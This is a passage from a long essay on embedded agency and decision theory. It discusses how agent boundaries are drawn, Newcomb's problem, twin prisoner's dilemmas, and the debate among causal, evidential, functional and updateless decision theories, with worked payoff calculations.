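If both conditions hold, she can safely assume that E is true while she decides. For example, the part of her plan that says what to do if it rains doesn't affect the weather and makes no difference on a sunny day, so this part of her observes rain. Another part observes sun. Someone who looks out of the window counts as observing the weather because her plan splits into these two parts.

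Garrabrant applies the definition to two puzzles in which a predictor reliably predicts the agent. In the first, Gary Drescher's, the agent can see a million dollars in a transparent box. The predictor put the money there only because it expected her to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. Garrabrant says the agent doesn't observe the first box's contents under the definition, because her choice affects them, which violates the first condition.

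In the second puzzle, from Vladimir Nesov, a predictor has tossed a coin. It landed tails, and the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it expected her to pay on tails. Her choice doesn't affect the coin, but it does affect what she gets if the coin lands heads, so the second condition fails and she doesn't count as observing that the coin landed tails.

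It sounds odd to deny that someone looking straight at a coin observes how it landed, so the definition is best read as an account of what she may take for granted when she decides. Read that way, it depends on what her choice affects, which is the point in dispute. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would say that her choice now can't affect a prediction made yesterday, so both conditions hold and she may take what she sees for granted. Under this definition, someone with a different view of what the agent affects will reach a different verdict on what she observes.

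Garrabrant also suggests that independence may be an assumption an agent makes in order to decide, whether or not it is exactly true. Someone looking at a coin that landed heads might assume that her decision makes no difference in the worlds where it landed tails. On this view, an agent draws a boundary for the decision at hand and can draw it incorrectly.

### Four conditions, four choices

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first making some choices. They divide a widely used account of agency, by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, into four conditions. For each condition, they identify a choice that someone has to make before checking whether a system meets it.

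| Condition | What someone has to choose first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings. | A boundary | A person feeling her way with a stick may or may not include the stick. |
| It is the source of its own actions. | The variables in a causal model | A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, but a bird is the source of its wingbeats. |
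| It has goals. | A rule for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of keeping it at 20°C. |
| It adapts its behaviour to pursue them. | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes. |

Abel and colleagues call these four choices a reference frame. A system is an agent if it meets all four conditions, so whether it is an agent depends on the frame.

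They make their best case for the third condition. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, but any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, because then no action is better than any other. Likewise, everything a rock does is consistent with the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't rule these goals out, so researchers add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

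Abel and colleagues say that they give neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Their informal argument also has a gap. They show that each condition depends on a choice and that different choices sometimes lead to different verdicts, but this doesn't imply that the verdict varies for every system. A thermostat may count as an agent in one reasonable frame and not in another, while a dog counts as one in all of them. Similarly, whether someone is rich depends on where we set the threshold, but a billionaire is rich at any reasonable threshold.

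They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They mention Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when this helps us predict or explain what it does, and that would be a reason to prefer some frames to others. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position. It defines an agent as something that can keep itself in existence, behaves like a stable object, and has some power to affect what lies outside it. All three conditions depend on how one divides the system from its surroundings, how coarsely one describes it, and over what period. But the paper maintains that this is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because these choices specify the level of description. One can compare how much agency two systems have if both are described with the same choices.

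Another objection is that someone has to choose the frame. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) warns that if an outside agent has to define the difference between a system and its surroundings, the result is an infinite regress. That outside agent would need a boundary too, and a further agent to draw it. This would be a serious problem if a system became an agent only when somebody drew a boundary around it. However, Abel and colleagues can avoid it by saying only that a system is an agent relative to one frame and not relative to another. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, whether or not anybody measures either.

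Experiments can also narrow down the choice of goals. A rock rolling towards a stream stops if we put a wall in front of it, while a thirsty dog heading for the same stream will go around the wall. We could still insist that the rock's goal was to roll until something stopped it, but this wouldn't help us predict what the rock will do next.

### Looking for the boundary in the system

A test for agency might find agents without anyone drawing a boundary first. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note that researchers who model agents often assume a causal model without much justification. They propose that an agent is, roughly, something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects, and they use this definition to build an algorithm that looks for agents in data.

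An ordinary thermostat switches on a heater when the room is cold. To apply the test, we replace the heater with a cooler, so that switching it on makes the room colder. The thermostat still switches on the cooler when the room is cold, so it fails the test. A controller that learns from experience would eventually start switching the cooler off instead, so it passes.

The result is less clear if a householder notices that the room is freezing and rewires the thermostat so that it leaves the cooler off in the cold. Whether the thermostat has adapted depends on whether we count her repairs as part of the process that produces its behaviour or as outside interference. The test usefully separates systems that respond to the effects of their actions from systems that don't, but we have to decide what belongs to the system before we apply it. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends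 on which variables appear in the causal model, and Abel and colleagues quote this remark to support their own view.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) asks what makes some regions of space contain agents when the same laws of physics apply whether or not a human is there. This problem is close to dxu's. To avoid relying on intuition, Biehl works with simple artificial universes, such as a grid of cells that all change according to one fixed rule. An entity in such a universe is a pattern spread over certain cells and moments.

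The pattern is already complete, including its future, so it can't do anything other than what it does. Biehl therefore compares it with another entity that could have been in its place. An entity acts at time t if some other possible history of the universe contains an entity that meets these conditions:

- At time t, it occupies the same cells as the first entity.
- At time t, every cell outside the two entities is in the same state in both histories.
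- One step later, the two entities differ.

Suppose a creature occupies a single cell. At noon the cell is in state 1, and a deterministic rule will turn it into state 3. In another possible history with identical surroundings, the cell is in state 2 at noon, and the same rule will turn it into state 4. When the creature goes into state 3, it is acting, because another creature could have occupied the same cell and gone into state 4.

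Biehl holds the surroundings fixed because an observer there couldn't have told the two creatures apart at noon, and so couldn't have predicted which of the two states would follow. He thinks we call events actions when they come from mechanisms we can't see or don't understand. People stopped taking lightning for an act of Zeus once they understood its causes, and he believes we would stop seeing human behaviour as action if we could follow everything that happens in a brain.

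This definition fits well with the idea that options belong to a description of the world and not to its laws. But it relies on a prior decision about which patterns count as entities. If every pattern counted, a purely random event could be part of an entity and would qualify as an action. Biehl proposes to count only patterns in which every part makes the rest more probable. In symbols, a pattern x is an entity if, for every way of dividing it into parts,

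log [p(x) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)] > 0

For example, if each half of a two-part pattern has probability 0.1 and the whole has probability 0.05, the ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5, so finding one half makes the other five times as likely. Biehl compares this with living things, since whole organisms are far more common than parts of organisms on their own. Soap bubbles also meet his criterion, but he doesn't claim that every entity is an agent. The criterion also allows entities to overlap, which is a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants a single boundary. An entity can also act, in Biehl's sense, without affecting its environment.

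A third approach uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that separate part of a model from the rest. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning what happens outside it gives us no more information about what is inside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of living organisms.

Markov blankets are too easy to find to tell us which systems are agents. Suppose ten dominoes stand in a row, and each usually knocks over the next but sometimes fails to. If we know whether dominoes 3 and 5 fell, learning whether the others fell gives us no more information about domino 4, so dominoes 3 and 5 are its blanket. Similarly, dominoes 3 and 7 are the blanket of the stretch from 4 to 6. Every stretch of the row has a blanket, even though none of these stretches is an agent.

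Blankets also depend on which variables the model includes, even when the physical system stays the same. Suppose the table sometimes shakes and can knock over any of the dominoes. If the model leaves out the shaking, dominoes 3 and 5 no longer separate domino 4 from the others, because domino 9 falling is some evidence that the table shook. We can restore the separation by adding the shaking to both the model and the blanket.

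Biehl objects instead that Friston's version picks out structures at a single moment. The Game of Life, an artificial universe of this kind, contains gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. If two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that treats each moment separately can't determine which of the two it is.

### Does it matter which boundary we choose?

None of these procedures finds a boundary without a prior choice of variables or entities. But we don't need one true boundary for every decision if we can convert between the possible boundaries and they lead to the same decision. Similarly, a passenger who walks at 5 km/h towards the front of a train moving at 100 km/h can correctly say that she is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train or 105 km/h relative to the ground. There is a rule for converting one speed into the other, and both give the same time for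 her arrival at the door. Abel and colleagues borrow the term "reference frame" but give no rules for converting between boundaries. Externalizing and internalizing are such rules, and Jiang works out an example from machine learning in which one can check what changes.

Jiang's learner sees one of two screens, A or B, with equal probability. It has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. Before the learner uses the screen, a processing step blurs it until A and B look the same. The learner therefore predicts a reward of 0.5 every time.

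If we treat the blurring as part of the environment, there is only one kind of screen, and its average reward is 0.5. The learner's prediction is exactly right. If we treat the blurring as part of the learner, the correct values are 1 for screen A and 0 for screen B, and the learner is wrong by 0.5 each time. A standard theorem guarantees a minimum average reward based on the learner's squared error, which is 0.25 here:

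Blurring in the environment: 0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5

Blurring in the learner: 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

The second guarantee is useless, since the reward is never negative. The learner acts the same way and earns the same reward in both cases. Jiang concludes that the theorem is at fault, and proves another that guarantees 0.5 wherever one draws the boundary. His proof relies only on the predictions the learner can make and how they compare with the data, not on assumptions about the true value of each screen.

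If the learner has only one action, the boundary can't affect what the learner should do. Suppose instead that it has two levers. Lever 1 gives a reward of 1 on screen A and 0.4 on screen B, so its average reward is 0.7. Lever 2 gives the same reward on both screens.

| Lever 2 pays | Best choice if the blurring is in the learner | Best choice if the blurring is in the environment |
|---|---|---|
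| 0.3 | Lever 1 on both screens | Lever 1 |
| 0.6 | Lever 1 on screen A, lever 2 on screen B | Lever 1 |

When lever 2 gives a reward of 0.3, the two boundaries assign the levers different values but lead to the same choice, because lever 1 is better on either screen. When lever 2 gives 0.6, they lead to different choices on screen B. The learner can't tell which screen it is looking at, so it can't pull lever 2 only on screen B. If it is stuck with the blurring, it should pull lever 1. The boundary that favors lever 2 on screen B is useful for a different decision, whether an engineer should remove the blurring. Removing it would raise the average reward from 0.7 to (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, so she can work out whether the improvement is worth making.

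This also explains what is wrong with drawing the boundary around the person and the weather together. That agent's best option might be "sunshine and no umbrella", but nothing compares its four options and brings about the best one. The matrix is mathematically valid and its outcomes are determinate, but the options can't be carried out. For decision-making, then, a boundary is acceptable only if whatever makes the decision can carry out the options that the boundary assigns to the agent. Many boundaries pass this test, including those that count a driver's actions as turns of the wheel or as choices of where to go.

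Boundaries that pass the test can still lead to different choices when they group people differently. Suppose two flatmates are each deciding whether to clean the kitchen. Cleaning lowers the cleaner's payoff by 3 and raises both flatmates' payoffs by 2. If we draw the boundary around one flatmate, cleaning changes her payoff by 2 − 3 = −1 whatever the other does, so she shouldn't clean. If we draw it around both and count their payoffs equally, the best option is for both to clean, which gives each of them 4 − 3 = 1 instead of the 0 they would get if neither cleaned.

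Both calculations are correct. If the flatmates can make an agreement that both will keep, they can decide that both will clean, and the larger boundary fits their decision. If nothing one flatmate does will influence the other, she can choose only whether she herself cleans, and the smaller boundary fits hers. It is harder to say which boundary fits if the flatmates are so similar that they always decide alike.

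## What does an agent control when the world contains copies or predictions of it?

Decision theorists usually use a case about twins to study agents who always decide alike. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, unable to communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own money. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The table shows what the agent gets.

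| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, defecting pays $1,000 more. But if the twins always choose alike, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur, and the agent does far better in the top left.

Nothing connects the twins' rooms, but their choices match as reliably as the movements of two robot joints linked by a rod. Do the twins have one degree of freedom each, or one between them?

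### Newcomb's problem

The same difficulty arises if the world contains only a prediction of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

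An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) treats her choice as evidence about the prediction:

f(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

f(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can't affect what is already in the box, so she gives "full" the same probability x whichever option she is considering:

f(one box) = 1,000,000x

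f(both boxes) = 1,000,000x + 1,000

EDT recommends one box. Under CDT, both boxes are $1,000 better whatever x is.

The predictor doesn't need to be very good for the two theories to disagree. If she is right with probability r, whichever choice the agent makes, EDT favours one box when

r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which means r > 0.5005. An accuracy above 50.05% is enough, and that is barely better than tossing a coin. The same figure applies to a twin who matches the agent's choice with probability r, because the payoffs are the same, with cooperating in place of taking one box.

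### Dillon's answer

Demski and Garrabrant wrote that an agent with copies might think it controls all of them or only itself, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself. Dillon saw nothing unclear in this. If the agent doesn't control the copies, he said, it has no reason to imagine that it does. He thought the agent could ignore the philosophy of the self and ask what its degrees of freedom are.

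The agent's motor neurons move her own arm, and nothing she does affects the other room, so according to CDT she should hold her twin's choice fixed while she compares her options.

There is a good case for taking both boxes. Suppose the back of the opaque box is glass and a friend is standing behind it. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes, and the agent knows this before choosing. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that if the opaque box is in fact empty, then by the normal rules of English, someone who took only that box would get an empty box.

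People who take one box usually end up richer. But defenders of CDT reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people, just as she could reward people who always choose the alphabetically first option. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor would be rewarding a method of choosing, whereas Newcomb's predictor cares only about what the agent takes.

They also have an example in which nobody rewards irrationality. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and Death, who predicts her perfectly, will be wherever she goes. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she follows CDT and expects to stay, she thinks Death will be in Damascus and prefers Aleppo. Once she expects to flee, she prefers to stay. James Joyce suggests that she should settle on probabilities that make the two options equally good,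 which means thinking that she has a 50.05% chance of staying and that Death has the same chance of being in Damascus:

f(stay) = 0.4995 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

f(flee) = 0.5005 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 499,500

Someone now offers her, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would give her a 50% chance of survival and cost $500 on average in travel, so it is also worth $499,500 before she pays for it. She therefore refuses to buy it, even though she knows she will certainly die without it. If she shouldn't imagine controlling where Death goes, she apparently shouldn't imagine escaping him either, but CDT has her imagine escaping.

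### One output in several places

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) takes the opposing view that an agent controls the output of a computation, wherever that computation runs. The agent is a program, S, whose input X consists of its memories and observations. If S returns Y on input X, then every larger program that calls S with input X receives Y. The choice of Y also affects programs that use a different subroutine whose outputs match those of S on all inputs or only some. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S, possibly in several places, and holds that S should return the output that leads to the best outcome for the whole program.

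His proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summed up a similar theory as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains a sense in which an agent can control a program that has no inputs, even though a control problem normally comes with a variable to set and looks meaningless without one. The universe program in the five-and-ten problem, which already contains the agent's code, is one such program.

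These ideas respond to the problem of embedding. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* says the aim is to treat the agent as part of the world in which it decides, and criticizes CDT for treating a decision as though it had no causes.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, develops the same approach using causal graphs. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe FDT agents as considering which output of their decision function, rather than which physical action, would lead to the best outcome. The usual example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6,288 + 1,048. If one shows 7,336, so will the other, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe writes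 down whatever a calculator shows. But if two calculators both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other in this sense.

In Newcomb's problem, the calculation goes like this:

1. The agent's model contains a variable D for the output of her decision procedure. One arrow runs from D to her action and another from D to the prediction.
2. She sets D to "one box". Her action follows, and so does the prediction, with 99% reliability. The box is full with probability 0.99, and the option is worth $990,000.
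3. She sets D to "both boxes". The box is now full with probability 0.01, and the option is worth $11,000.
4. Her procedure outputs "one box".

A CDT agent does the same kind of surgery one step later, on her action instead of D, so the change doesn't affect the prediction.

FDT's figures here are the same as EDT's, but the two theories disagree about the kitten. The parasite isn't predicting anybody, so no arrow runs from D to infection. (In a similar case about smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a hidden condition affects which procedure the agent runs. She can't change that by choosing.)

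| Theory | What the agent varies | Chance the box is full: one box / both | Chance of the parasite: pet / leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her evidence about what she does | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| CDT | Her action | x / x | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| FDT | The output of her procedure | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

### Choosing a whole policy

In a later version of UDT, the agent chooses what to do for every possible observation at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets this out as a search over input-output mappings. The program computes

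EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

for each mapping f. The sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the program implements f, and U(E) is the value of E. It finds the best mapping and then returns whatever that mapping gives for the input it received.

In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts what the agent would do if it saw the million dollars. The agent has two possible observations and two possible actions, so there are four mappings from observations to actions.

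| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The second mapping is best, so an agent who sees the million dollars leaves the $1,000. An agent who follows EDT or CDT would take it, since she already knows that the other box is full.

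*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a harsher example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. If she had expected the agent to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. FDT tells the agent to take the left box. A policy of taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, so it beats paying $100 every time, as long as burning to death is less bad than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

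MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must agree that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one. Demski replied in the comments that the agent is like a gambler who accepted excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. The comparison is imperfect because this agent can still go right, whereas a gambler can't change her bet after the dice land. Other commenters pointed out that following MacAskill's principle also turns out badly in Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he can tell that she will pay him $1,000 in the city. Once she is there, she gains nothing by paying, so if she follows the principle she won't pay, and the driver won't rescue her.

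In notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares denied that his view passes up guaranteed payoffs, arguing that an agent can't defect while her perfect twin cooperates, so the payoff for doing so was never available. This is a good answer for perfect twins, but it is less convincing for the bomb, because the predictor can make mistakes and the agent would be one of the rare people who go left and burn.

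### Which processes run the same algorithm?

To use FDT, an agent needs to know which things in the world depend on the output of its decision procedure. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter. Suppose a foreign calculator differs from ours only in that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means here, the calculator gives the negative of each correct answer, but if people there use the sign for positive numbers, it gives the same answers as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes and a choice about how to interpret them. If a predictor's simulation can be interpreted in both ways, FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice. And if almost any mapping from physical states to computations is allowed, part of the US economy might also count as running the agent's algorithm.

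One commenter answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation converts each one's answers into the other's, so it doesn't matter whether we call their algorithms the same. A simulation could likewise output "une boîte" where the agent outputs "one box".

That seems right as far as the agent's decision goes. Suppose her twin's controls are wired backwards, so that the twin does the opposite of whatever their shared reasoning concludes. If the agent cooperates, she gets nothing, and if she defects, she gets $1,001,000, so she should defect. To work this out, she only has to know how the twin's action varies with her own conclusion, not whether the twin runs "the same" algorithm.

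The example of the economy is harder to dismiss. We can learn something about the calculators from a translation that is fixed in advance and works for every sum, but not from one invented afterwards to match one day's share prices to one decision, because it wouldn't predict the next case. Requiring translations to be fixed in advance and work generally rules out many accidental matches, but it isn't a full theory of when two processes depend on the same function. Demski accepts that this is a big challenge and that a successful account shouldn't make the economy vary with the agent's choice. He thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms suffer. He also suggests that the dependence could be partly subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, although he would prefer less indeterminacy.

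### Imperfect copies

How alike do two agents have to be? Suppose there is a probability s that the twin runs exactly the agent's procedure. Otherwise, the twin decides independently and cooperates with probability c. Under FDT,

f(cooperate) = 1,000,000 × [s + (1 − s)c]

f(defect) = 1,000,000 × (1 − s)c + 1,000

and cooperating is better if s is above 0.001. A chance of more than one in a thousand that they share a procedure is enough. This fits the earlier threshold, because if s is 0.001 and c is one half, the twin matches the agent 50.05% of the time.

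However, FDT doesn't treat every accurate prediction as depending on the agent's decision. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She might be right 90% of the time, but she isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so s is zero and FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most real predictors would be more like this one than like a simulator. If so, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of taking one box was much of the reason for proposing FDT.

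Several commenters thought an agent should take both boxes here. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an English agent who leaves the $1,000 behind gets nothing. EDT can agree, since an agent who knows her nationality and that the predictor used nothing else learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice. Demski is more sympathetic to MacAskill, but suggests that nationality might not be entirely separate from reasoning. If a tenth of Scots choose as they do partly because of a fairy tale they all read as children, another Scot who read it might share some of her reasoning with them. If she had chosen differently, they might have too, though perhaps not enough of them to change the prediction.

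MacAskill also objects that FDT makes a sharp distinction where the physical differences are gradual. We could start with a mere physical cause, like the parasite, that affects both the agent's choice and the money, and gradually make it more like a predictor. At some point, FDT's advice would suddenly change. Commenters replied that all decisions have such points, just as a traveller's choice between two hotels flips when one price rises past the other.

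But near that point, it hardly matters which hotel the traveller chooses. If dependence on an algorithm is all or nothing, a tiny physical change could move the advantage of taking one box from −$1,000 to $999,000. If dependence comes in degrees, the advantage passes smoothly through zero and the commenters are right. The formula above is smooth only because it treats an imperfect copy as having some probability of being a perfect one. Nobody has shown how to calculate s for a real process.

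### Supposing that a program does what it doesn't

An FDT agent who asks what would happen if her procedure gave a different output from the one it actually gives is supposing something logically impossible. Schwarz points out that mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, where they accept anything that follows from a false assumption. If FDT worked that way, the false supposition would imply that the opaque box is both full and empty. The agent in the five-and-ten problem ran into much the same trouble when it found a spurious proof.

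Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no account of how these suppositions work, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent who has worked out her own output and then supposes a different one is supposing something she knows to be false.

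Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose something possible, that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This seems to work if a predictor has studied her, since the predictor would have studied a different kind of agent and filled the box. It doesn't work for a twin who reasons as she does only by coincidence, because a change in one wouldn't change the other. For the twin's choice to change too, the agent has to imagine their shared procedure giving a different answer.

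An agent who follows FDT may have to imagine changes to facts she would rather hold fixed, such as her own existence. Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist. Suppose that he values a happy, childless life at 50, a miserable life with children at 10 and never existing at 0, and is 90% sure that his father followed FDT. Under FDT, remaining childless is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 and having children is worth 10, so he should have children and be miserable. CDT holds his existence fixed, so it recommends remaining childless.

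Schwarz would rather get cooperation by changing what agents want. In his version of the twins' case, two prisoners get 1 year each if both stay silent and 5 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own adds the two sentences together, which gives 2 years if both stay silent and 10 in every other case, so silence is never worse for her and is better if her twin is silent too. Caring about her twin in this way is like counting both flatmates' payoffs equally, except that each prisoner still controls only herself. Changing what agents want doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

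MacAskill would keep CDT and apply it to character as well as to actions. Defecting can be the right act even if it is better to be a person who cooperates, because other people may respond to a person's character. A choice about character comes before the choice of an act, so it can cause a prediction that the act comes too late to affect.

Demski doubts that CDT avoids the problem of dependence on algorithms. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The simulation cooperates whenever the robot does, so the robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation directly than to discover that the two run on separate computers. A CDT agent could test this by letting a coin choose its move. If the simulation had no access to the coin, their moves would stop matching. But the test shows only that the robot and the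 simulation can make different moves, which is consistent with FDT. It doesn't show what happens when both choose by the same reasoning.

### What "I" refers to

Demski and Garrabrant's remark about copies leaves open what an agent means by "I". *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarises Dai's idea as "You're all your copies at once." Soares similarly told Carlsmith that if two exact copies are in identical-looking rooms, there is no further fact about which of them is "you", and when you act, you act in both places.

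Most real cases don't involve exact copies. For these cases, Soares distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm. Two people in a simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, yet draw completely different pictures if asked to. Soares says the calculation controls what both players do in the game, but neither player controls the other. He doesn't think he can personally control the past in Newcomb's problem; he thinks only the algorithm he shares with the predictor's model can. Carlsmith identifies with his whole self, so the idea of controlling something light years away still feels like magic to him, but he suspects that much of this is a question of how best to talk about it.

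Soares therefore agrees with Dillon that one body doesn't control another. Dillon infers that the agent should hold her twin's choice fixed, but this doesn't follow, because the two choices may vary together without either controlling the other. Even if they do, that alone doesn't mean she should treat them as varying together in her reasoning, since infection and petting the kitten are also correlated and FDT holds infection fixed. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as stuck, with each side holding to its intuitions.

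CDT, FDT and UDT all give the agent the definite set of options Dillon asked for. CDT and FDT both compare "one box" with "both boxes", and UDT searches an explicit list of mappings. The theories differ on whether the options set the movement of one body or the output of a procedure that several bodies may follow. In a Cartesian frame, CDT gives the agent's matrix a column for each possible choice by her twin, while FDT makes the twin's choice part of each row.

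We can't choose between these matrices by counting motor neurons, because the twins have two full sets whether their choices are independent or must match. Copies therefore give more reason to doubt that there is a unique correct description of what an agent controls than to doubt that she has options. Two people could agree about the boxes, the predictor's record and every physical event in the room, and still disagree about whether taking one box is worth $990,000 or is worth $1,000 less than taking both.

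## Can an agent choose well without a fixed set of alternatives?

The theories that disagree about Newcomb's problem all start from a set of alternatives and assume that something definite would follow from each, even those the agent doesn't take. Several researchers have tried to do without one of these assumptions. A choice between $1 and $100 is enough to show how their agents choose and what each proposal still assumes.

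### Finding out which world is actual

The most radical proposal is that decisions don't change anything. Shminux (2018), in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, compares a decision-maker to a car passenger who believes he is driving. The passenger watches the landscape go by, updates his map, and experiences some of his predictions as choices. In this view, deciding means finding out which possible world is the actual one.

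To analyse a decision problem, Shminux lists the possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities, and looks for the kind of agent who does best. The case of the twins has only two possible worlds. Twins who reason alike can't choose differently, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. He says that their sitting in separate rooms adds no information.

He treats the choice between $1 and $100 in the same way. With small probability p, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. He takes this to mean that she attempts one thing and finds that she has done the other.

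| | No ray | Ray | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to take $100 | 100 | 1 − 1,000 = −999 | 100 − 1,099p |
| Attempts to take $1 | 1 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 | 1 − 901p |

Attempting to take the $100 is better as long as p is below one half.

The result depends on sorting the worlds by what she attempts. If she is sure that she will attempt to take the $1, and sorts the worlds by which sum she ends up with, she makes the same mistake as Demski and Garrabrant's agent with the two paths. She ends up with the $100 only if a ray strikes her, which makes those worlds worth −$900, so she prefers the $1. To get the right answer, she has to include worlds in which she attempts something she is sure she won't attempt.

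Jessica Taylor raised this problem in the comments. She said that the worlds are easy to list if the environment is already a function from the agent's policy to outcomes, but that often the environment isn't such a function, and nobody has formally specified how to list the worlds in those cases. One of her examples is a game in which two players each pick 0 or 1. The first gets nine times the second's number minus her own, and the second gets ten times the first's number minus her own.

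| | Second picks 0 | Second picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First picks 0 | 0, 0 | 9, −1 |
| First picks 1 | −1, 10 | 8, 9 |

Each player gains 1 by picking 0, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pick 1 than if both pick 0. The list of four worlds, one for each pair of choices, is correct, but it isn't enough for the first player to decide what to pick. She also needs to know how likely the second player is to pick 1 in the worlds where she picks 1, and how likely in the worlds where she picks 0. If each player tries to find this out by simulating the other, neither will ever finish.

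Shminux replied that listing worlds requires no simulation, and that the probabilities come from learning more about the players. He added that he wasn't proposing a decision theory, because one would require a freedom of choice that he doesn't believe in. This makes his view consistent, but it doesn't help the first player decide. She can't find out which world is actual before she chooses, because that partly depends on her choice. *Learning can be deciding* makes a similar point about the temperature of a room in ten minutes, which depends on whether the person asking will open the windows, turn on the air conditioning or set fire to the furniture.

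dxu also took part in this discussion. Shminux had claimed that listing worlds protects an agent from predictors who are out to punish her. dxu imagined a perfect predictor who works out which of two buttons a world-listing agent will press, and pays $1,000,000 for pressing the other one. That agent never wins, while an agent of another kind who presses a button at random wins half the time. Shminux answered a simpler version of this objection by saying that the better world isn't a possible one for the agent who lists worlds. That seems right, but it means that she must know what kind of agent she is before she can write the list, and the list was supposed to help her find out.

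Shminux and Taylor came closer to agreeing on physics. She described a world with a detailed level and a coarse one, much like List's, and called the two compatible if the coarse level permits everything that happens at the detailed level. Shminux accepted this as long as she replaced "true" with "useful", and compared decision theory to the laws of thermodynamics, which emerge from the behaviour of molecules. Dillon had defended channels in almost the same way, using the ideal gas law.

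### Supposing a different program

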